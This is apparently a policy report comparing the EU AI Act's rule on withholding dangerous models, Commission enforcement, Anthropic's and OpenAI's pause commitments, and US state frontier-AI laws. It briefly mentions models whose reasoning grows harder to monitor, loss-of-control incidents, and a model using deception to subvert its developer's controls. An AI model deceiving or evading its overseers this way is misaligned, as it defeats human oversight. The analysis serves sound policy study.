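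Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the larger company's turnover tripled to EUR 60 billion in the year of the fine, the EUR 600 million maximum would be 1% of that year's turnover. Losing the European market for a few months could cost such a company more than the fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can ask for access to the file. According to the recital that Springlex reproduces with Article 94, providers also have, where needed, the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's product surveillance rules. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

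The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court. A signatory that made a weak determination in 2027 might therefore have to defend it in the 2030s.

### A signatory and a provider that refused to sign

Meta said it would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act, PPC Land reported. Meta was still subject to the Commission's powers.

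| | Signatory | Provider that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Must assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Has promised to hold back a model without a favourable determination | Yes | No |
| What the Commission examines first | Adherence to the Code | The provider's explanation of its own measures |
| Can point to the Code to reduce a fine | Yes, for commitments it has implemented | Not for commitments it never made |
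| The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each discover the same serious cyber risk just before launching a model. The signatory has promised to stop, add safeguards and reassess the model, even if nobody outside the company knows about the risk. The non-signatory may decide that its existing filters are enough mitigation under Article 55, and launch. The Commission would then have to learn of the risk, gather evidence and request a restriction, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

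If a signatory breaks its promise and launches the model anyway, the Commission has to follow the same procedure as it would against a non-signatory, but it has an easier case to make. It can ask to see the company's determination, and the company would struggle to justify not having one. Against a non-signatory, the Commission would have to argue about whether an entirely different approach to risk was adequate.

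### What the Commission has done since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Stanciuc reported that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to later requests.

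The Scientific Panel met for the first time shortly before enforcement began. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and AI systems that help improve themselves. The Commission does not mention a qualified alert in its account of the panel's work.

By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or any Article 92 evaluation, interim measure or fine against a model provider. It could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but the companies themselves made the best-known decisions to hold back models in 2026, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

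In a parliamentary reply reported in June, Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández quotes her in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* as saying that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit was less than half the size that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a year earlier.

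### Speed

The Act sets no deadline by which the Commission must finish an inquiry or request a measure. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages providers to cooperate informally while they are still training a model. Informal talks could work faster than formal proceedings if a company is willing to listen, because it can change its plans before launch, but a company determined to launch can use them to gain time.

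The early record gives some reason for doubt. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during the year before its full powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*), but the panel first met too late to help much in that year. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission's public cases had not gone beyond requests for information. That pace is not unreasonable for a new regulator dealing with a disputed legal question, but a company can launch and replace a model in less than four months.

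Interim measures are the Commission's best legal answer to this problem. Companies cannot know how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency until it uses them successfully.

### Expertise

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to back the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that their open letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about things like their computing power and evaluation results. The most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

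For technical expertise, the Commission has its own staff, the 60 panel members and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom it appointed Lead Scientific Adviser to the AI Office. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, which may make it harder to appoint people who have recently tested frontier models for the companies that built them.

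More experts would not settle every dispute. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Evaluators could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but the AI Office would still have to judge whether the remaining safeguards were good enough and defend that judgement in court.

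### Access

Voluntary access depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but later did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Martino Lena. Virkkunen responded in June that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

On paper, the July regulation addresses most of this concern, because the Commission can demand the same access that a company's employees have and fine a provider that refuses. But the office can act before launch only if it knows that a model exists and has a reason to examine it.

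### American pressure

Most of the leading developers that have signed the chapter are American, and so is Meta. Requesting that one of them withdraw a model could start a trade dispute with the United States, and the withdrawal would cut off European businesses that use the model. The Commission might therefore prefer to negotiate a restriction even where the evidence supported a recall.

The Commission says it will not give way. In June 2026 Apple decided not to introduce its Siri AI in the EU. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) described European regulators as unwilling to budge. Virkkunen said this was Apple's own decision and that nothing in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, prevented the launch. This is weak evidence of how the Commission would act under the AI Act, because it is easier to defend a rule when a company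 withholds a product than to remove one that people already use.

The Commission also wants American support for a global AI agreement. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU failed to win over President Trump and renewed its push for an agreement after the US midterm elections in November. Seeking that support gives the Commission a diplomatic reason to avoid a confrontation, though there is no public evidence that trade pressure has changed the outcome of a case under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The decision whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test of whether these pressures affect enforcement.

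## How developers' own pause commitments compare

A company's own promise to stop may matter more than the Act in the weeks before a launch, because the Commission has not yet shown that it can act quickly. AI companies published such pause commitments before the Code existed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and most of the current text dates back to 2023.

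The withholding measure applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI regardless of their own policies. Meta did not sign the Code, so any commitment it makes to withhold a model is voluntary under EU law.

### Six questions

| Question | Measure 4.2 of the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | The signatory may "only proceed" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable | "We will delay" a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | High capability: no release until risks are "sufficiently minimized". Critical capability: "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
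| Does it cover training, internal use or release? | All three, though the listed restrictions concern only the market | "AI development and deployment" | Mainly release at High; development as well at Critical |
| Who decides? | The signatory; the Code names no one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a trust | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
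| Is there an exception if competitors proceed? | No | The promise itself depends on what competitors do | Yes, with three conditions |
| Can the company change it alone? | Not the measure, but it can revise its criteria or leave the Code | Yes, with its board's approval | Yes |
| What follows a breach? | A fine, if the same conduct breaks the AI Act | An internal investigation and correction | An internal investigation and correction |

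The policies also cover fewer risks than the Code does. Anthropic sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none specifically for hacking or manipulation. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework and put nuclear and radiological weapons on a list of research topics that has no thresholds for stopping a model. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could manipulate voters on a large scale might pass both companies' policies and still fail an acceptance determination under the Code.

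Neither policy sets a penalty for a breach. Anthropic updates its board quarterly on reports of noncompliance and commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures but do not assess the merits of its decisions.

A deadline Anthropic missed in 2024 gives some idea of what follows a breach. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed the problems, judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic was changing a deadline it had set for itself and missed. Some American state laws allow penalties for a company that departs from its published framework.

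### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as PC Gamer reported when the company dropped the commitment. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, Anthropic made a more general commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

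This commitment is very close to the Code's withholding measure, which the Commission published eight weeks later. Both texts allowed a developer to proceed with training or release only if the risk was acceptable.

Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, calls it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic says it made the old promise regardless of whether other developers would do the same, and changed it in response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

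The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophic harm. That would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and assess its models' alignment. It does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

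An appendix sets out what remains of the pause commitment. It has three scenarios:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.
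- A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

The first two scenarios leave a large gap. If three companies are close together at the frontier and one of them is careless, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. This is probably the most likely state of a competitive industry, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would find it hardest to pause voluntarily. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

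The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also qualifies if the rate of progress in AI research roughly doubles for reasons probably related to automation. The doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI.

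Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year (3 × 3), twice the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not by 18. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by as much.

A model could therefore give serious help to someone building a biological weapon without being "highly capable", and the appendix would not require a delay. Anthropic promises to keep strong protections on such models and expects those protections to be good enough. It still decides, in a published Risk Report, whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. But its voluntary policy no longer includes the old rule against training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

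### The criticism and the defence

The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, thezvi adds that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. This criticism has force even if the new policy is wiser, since employees may have joined a company, and officials may have trusted it, because of a promise it could withdraw without their agreement.

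Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes within Anthropic, defends them by arguing that such specific commitments were a mistake. According to thezvi's summary, he prefers aspirational goals. A practical argument for this view is that Anthropic wrote its early thresholds before it knew how to test for them, and a rule fixed too soon can require a pause over a minor danger and miss a serious one. For example, Anthropic decided in 2024 that a model able to copy itself and adapt, at the level it had first considered, would not need the stronger safeguards it had originally attached to that ability.

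That argument supports better thresholds more than it supports dropping the duty to stop. Anthropic could have kept its unilateral promise and added an exception for the situation it feared, in which a careless competitor was moving ahead. By its own account that situation had not arisen, so the old rule would still have applied. The company would have had less certainty, because competitors and investors would have known that it might have to stop, but a pause commitment is supposed to have that effect.

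The deeper disagreement is about what a pause by one company achieves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and that the industry needs to slow down. His argument is strong if a pause simply hands the lead to a less careful developer, but weaker if the delay is short or the model is so far ahead that no competitor could quickly replace it.

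Anthropic has kept the freedom to pause for any reason. Version 3.1 made this explicit in April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording. In the current text, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix does not require it. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards and said it might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that investors do not always punish a short pause, but it is little evidence of what a longer one would cost.

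### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving novices meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. Read alone, the word "specified" would let the halt end as soon as OpenAI had written these measures down. Another passage largely prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently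 minimise the risks during development.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and by 18 August it had not yet updated the framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and a significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. Some training and testing of Astra continued under those requirements.

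The published wording leaves it unclear whether this kept the promise. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, and that by 18 August it had specified the necessary safeguards. A critic could reply that "halt further development" means stopping all development, and that a company still revising its rules had not finished specifying its safeguards. No outside body is responsible for deciding which reading is right. The withholding measure is just as unclear about training, but the AI Office can issue guidance on it.

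Both companies also promise to stop for AI that automates AI research, but their thresholds are difficult to compare. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the example of an advance like that from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks. OpenAI's fivefold speedup is a larger multiple than Anthropic's doubling, but OpenAI measures from 2024 and Anthropic from the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. If progress had already become much faster for other reasons, Anthropic's test could be the harder one to meet.

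### Exceptions for competitors

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The written exception is narrower than that. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area. It must meet three conditions:

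- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

These conditions prevent a company from matching the worst competitor exactly, but they do not ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the earlier worked example, a model had a 2% yearly chance of causing severe harm without safeguards, and the signatory's limit was 0.5%. Suppose a rival's safeguards prevent 20% of the harm and the signatory weakens its own until they prevent only 30%. The signatory is still more protective than the rival, but its remaining risk is 1.4%, almost three times its limit. If the rival's model has already greatly increased the danger to the world, the signatory might also argue that it has not meaningfully increased the overall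 risk. It would then satisfy OpenAI's exception while breaking the withholding measure.

The measure has no such exception, and neither do the recitals on precaution and proportionality. A signatory that weakened the safeguards in its Framework would still need a new determination that the risks are acceptable with those changes.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the risk from the industry's AI systems is high in absolute terms and Anthropic's justification relies partly on its own small share of that risk, the report must also compare its models with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. Where this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. This is a serious internal check, but the Code's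 drafters removed the cost-benefit route to resuming work, and a signatory cannot restore it through its own policy.

### When a rival's release can change the estimate

A competitor's conduct is still relevant evidence. Article 55 concerns risks that may stem from the provider's own model, and a competitor's release can change how much harm that model would cause.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a signatory's limit for cyber risk is a 0.5% yearly chance of severe harm. Its new model would add 0.8%, so it withholds the model. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards, which creates a 2% chance of severe harm that nobody can reverse. Because most criminals will now use the free, unguarded model, the signatory reassesses and finds that releasing its own would raise the total from 2% to 2.3%. That increase of 0.3 percentage points is below the same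 0.5% limit, so the signatory can reasonably determine that the risk is acceptable.

Now suppose the rival's model is weaker at the most dangerous steps, so the signatory's model would still add 0.8 points. The signatory argues that this is small compared with the 2% already present, but the release would increase the total risk by 40%. The signatory has not changed its estimate and is using the rival's conduct to excuse a risk it had judged unacceptable, which the withholding measure does not allow.

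A signatory that relies on the first kind of argument should have evidence that the rival's model is available to the same people, can do the same dangerous things about as well, and will remain available. If the rival could withdraw its model next month, the signatory should list that in its Model Report as a condition that would undermine its argument. The safety margin must also cover the possibility that criminals prefer the signatory's model because it is more reliable or easier to use.

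The argument works only for some risks. A freely available rival can make a model's help with hacking less significant, but it doesn't make the signatory's own model less likely to escape its developers' control. A loss-of-control risk of 0.8% stays at 0.8% whatever competitors do. A rival's release can even increase the risk from a second model, for instance if attackers combine the two.

The AI Office's warning against routine use of marginal-risk clauses still applies, since total risk can grow even when each company seems to add little. But a risk estimate that assumed criminals had no alternative to the model would be wrong. The best reading of the Code is that a developer may consider a competitor's release when estimating its own model's risk, but must not change its limit on acceptable risk in response.

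### Separate documents for the regulator

A signatory can give the AI Office a Framework that is separate from the policy it is best known for. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to cover both the Code and California's frontier AI law, and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

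Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance documents. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic considers most important, while the other documents address further legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53. A company could instead use one document. METR's template covers both the Code and the California law, with a key that distinguishes the passages derived from each.

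Keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from its commitments under the Code helps the regulator, because weakening the policy does not weaken those commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed a general commitment not to proceed with unacceptable risk. As a signatory to the Code, it still has nearly the same commitment under Measure 4.2.

The division can also confuse readers, because OpenAI's published summary refers them to the Preparedness Framework, which contains the exception for competitors. If OpenAI applied that exception to a model covered by the Code, the withholding measure would override it. A public summary that stated the stopping rule in full would prevent this confusion.

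A company can use different definitions in its public Risk Report and its Model Report, but the facts in them should agree. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the industry's total risk is small. If Anthropic did so for a model it sells in the EU, the AI Office could cite that statement and ask why Anthropic judged the risk acceptable in its Model Report. Anthropic might have a good answer, because a risk can be significant without being unacceptable.

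### Where the voluntary promises are stricter

The two companies promise some things that the Code does not require, or does not require clearly.

OpenAI's promise on Critical models expressly covers development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it is clearer about training than the withholding measure. The promise matters most for a model that OpenAI never intends to sell, because lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers such a model. OpenAI has also added a much more immediate rule for its research. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

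Anthropic's second scenario could also delay a model that the Code would allow. The Code lets a signatory proceed once it has judged the risks acceptable by its own criteria. If all of Anthropic's close competitors had stronger overall safeguards for highly capable models, Anthropic would have to delay until it caught up, even if it had already judged the risks acceptable. The Code calls for signatories to adopt the state of the art but does not expressly make release conditional on matching competitors.

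Both companies also commit to more public disclosure than the Code requires in some respects. OpenAI must publicly announce any use of its exception for competitors, whereas a signatory that revises its Framework need only inform the AI Office. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers some models only its staff use. It must also publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The AI Office would receive a Model Report on that model only if Anthropic placed it on the market.

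At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the whole report and comment publicly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could notice a weak decision before launch.

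## What American state laws say about stopping a release

A developer cannot rewrite a statute as it can its own pause commitment. California and New York each passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of models that posed too great a risk. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York repealed its prohibition before the law's current effective date.

Three states have laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None requires a developer to hold back a model that it considers too dangerous. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a promise to stop a release can become binding if it is in the framework.

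### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU threshold, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

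The prohibition also covered the developer's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could not have given it to its staff for routine work. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act prevents that.

The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
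- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

It did not put a number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

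Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and operation of every copy it controlled. Its safety protocol had to describe in detail when it would do so. These requirements covered training more clearly than the EU Code's withholding measure does. But a shutdown, like a recall under the Code, could not have reached copies of published weights on other people's computers.

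The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke these rules. Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). In the same message, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

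The first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold. The second applies more to the bill's paperwork requirements than to its prohibition, which depended on the risk of critical harm and would not have stopped the release of a large but harmless model. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations despite his first objection, but left out the prohibition.

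Supporters of the bill thought the veto was risky. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, warned in a statement published by the California State Senate that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 later kept that approach.

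### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under the bill's text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against that risk before deployment.

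Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime for a person. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if:

- its activities were a substantial factor;
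- the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of them;
- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. The Act also allowed injunctions, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a deployment.

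In practice, the Attorney General would probably have needed a warning from inside the company to learn of the danger in time. The Act let the office see the developer's safety protocol on request and required the developer to keep detailed test records, but it did not expressly give the office those records before launch.

### What counts as an unreasonable risk

Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk." Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the New York text left the meaning to later regulation or litigation. A court would probably have drawn on negligence law, which compares the likelihood and severity of harm with the burden of preventing it.

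Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing a model creates a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected damage to $10 million. Releasing the model without the safeguard looks unreasonable, because the developer could have spent $5 million to avoid $40 million of expected damage. Releasing it with the safeguard is a harder case, because the court would have to weigh the remaining $10 million against the model's benefits, and deaths are much harder to value in dollars than economic damage.

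This test's main advantage over the Code's is that the developer does not set the limit. A signatory could meet its own very lenient acceptance criteria and still lose in a New York court.

The disadvantage is that a developer would have had to guess how a judge might later assess a danger that had never occurred, with a penalty of up to $10 million if it guessed wrong. WRVO (2025) reported that technology companies urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill on the broader ground that it would stifle innovation.

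### How the prohibition disappeared

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained in her signing memorandum of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The prohibition's undefined term "unreasonable risk" is an obvious example of what she meant, though the quoted sentence does not single out the prohibition.

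Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaces the entire original article with a new one modelled on California's SB 53. The new text does not include the prohibition.

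| | As passed in June 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of who is covered | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Rule on release | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk |
| Safeguards | The developer must implement appropriate ones | The developer must follow its own framework |
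| Does "deploy" include the developer's own use? | Yes, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

The new version broadens what counts as catastrophic by lowering the threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and by adding harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

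The prohibition may technically have applied for about a week in March 2026. The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March counting from Hochul's signature. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that postponed the Act to 1 January 2027. The repeal also takes effect on that date, so the prohibition will not return.

The Act's sponsors still presented it as a victory, saying in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that it set a new floor for AI safety despite millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies. That reasonably describes the reporting rules that survived, but the original bill would also have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

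### What the three laws require instead

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became the model for the other two laws. A State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed the bill as it progressed. They turned "safety and security protocols" into frontier AI frameworks, limited these to large developers, and restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

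Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act follows the California text closely but adds annual independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
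| Duty to halt a dangerous model | None | None | None |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The framework and audit duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. None of these requirements obliges the developer to decide against release or internal use if the safeguards are inadequate. The California and New York legislatures both stated in their findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due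 care.

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or security, but should explain the nature of the redactions where it can. It must also summarize for the state, normally every three months, any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries could cover a model that the company never releases, for which the EU's AI Office might receive no Model Report.

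All three laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if a model had used deception to subvert its developer's controls. The deception would also have to have shown a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.

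New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has not filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model's safety, so a developer that has filed can still release a dangerous model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

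The Illinois law's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended this general approach at the signing. According to the Daily Herald, he said governments had made earlier inventions such as cars and air travel safe enough for people to trust, rather than banning them or leaving them alone. The comparison only partly supports his case, because aviation regulators can ground aircraft they consider unsafe.

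### When a promise to stop becomes enforceable

Suppose a framework states that the company will not release a model that can help novices make a biological weapon until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. If the company releases the model without that confirmation, it has not followed its framework. The three laws treat this breach as follows:

- In California, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, so a promise of this kind already has legal force.
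- In New York, the amended RAISE Act expressly penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. A more detailed framework should be easier to enforce.
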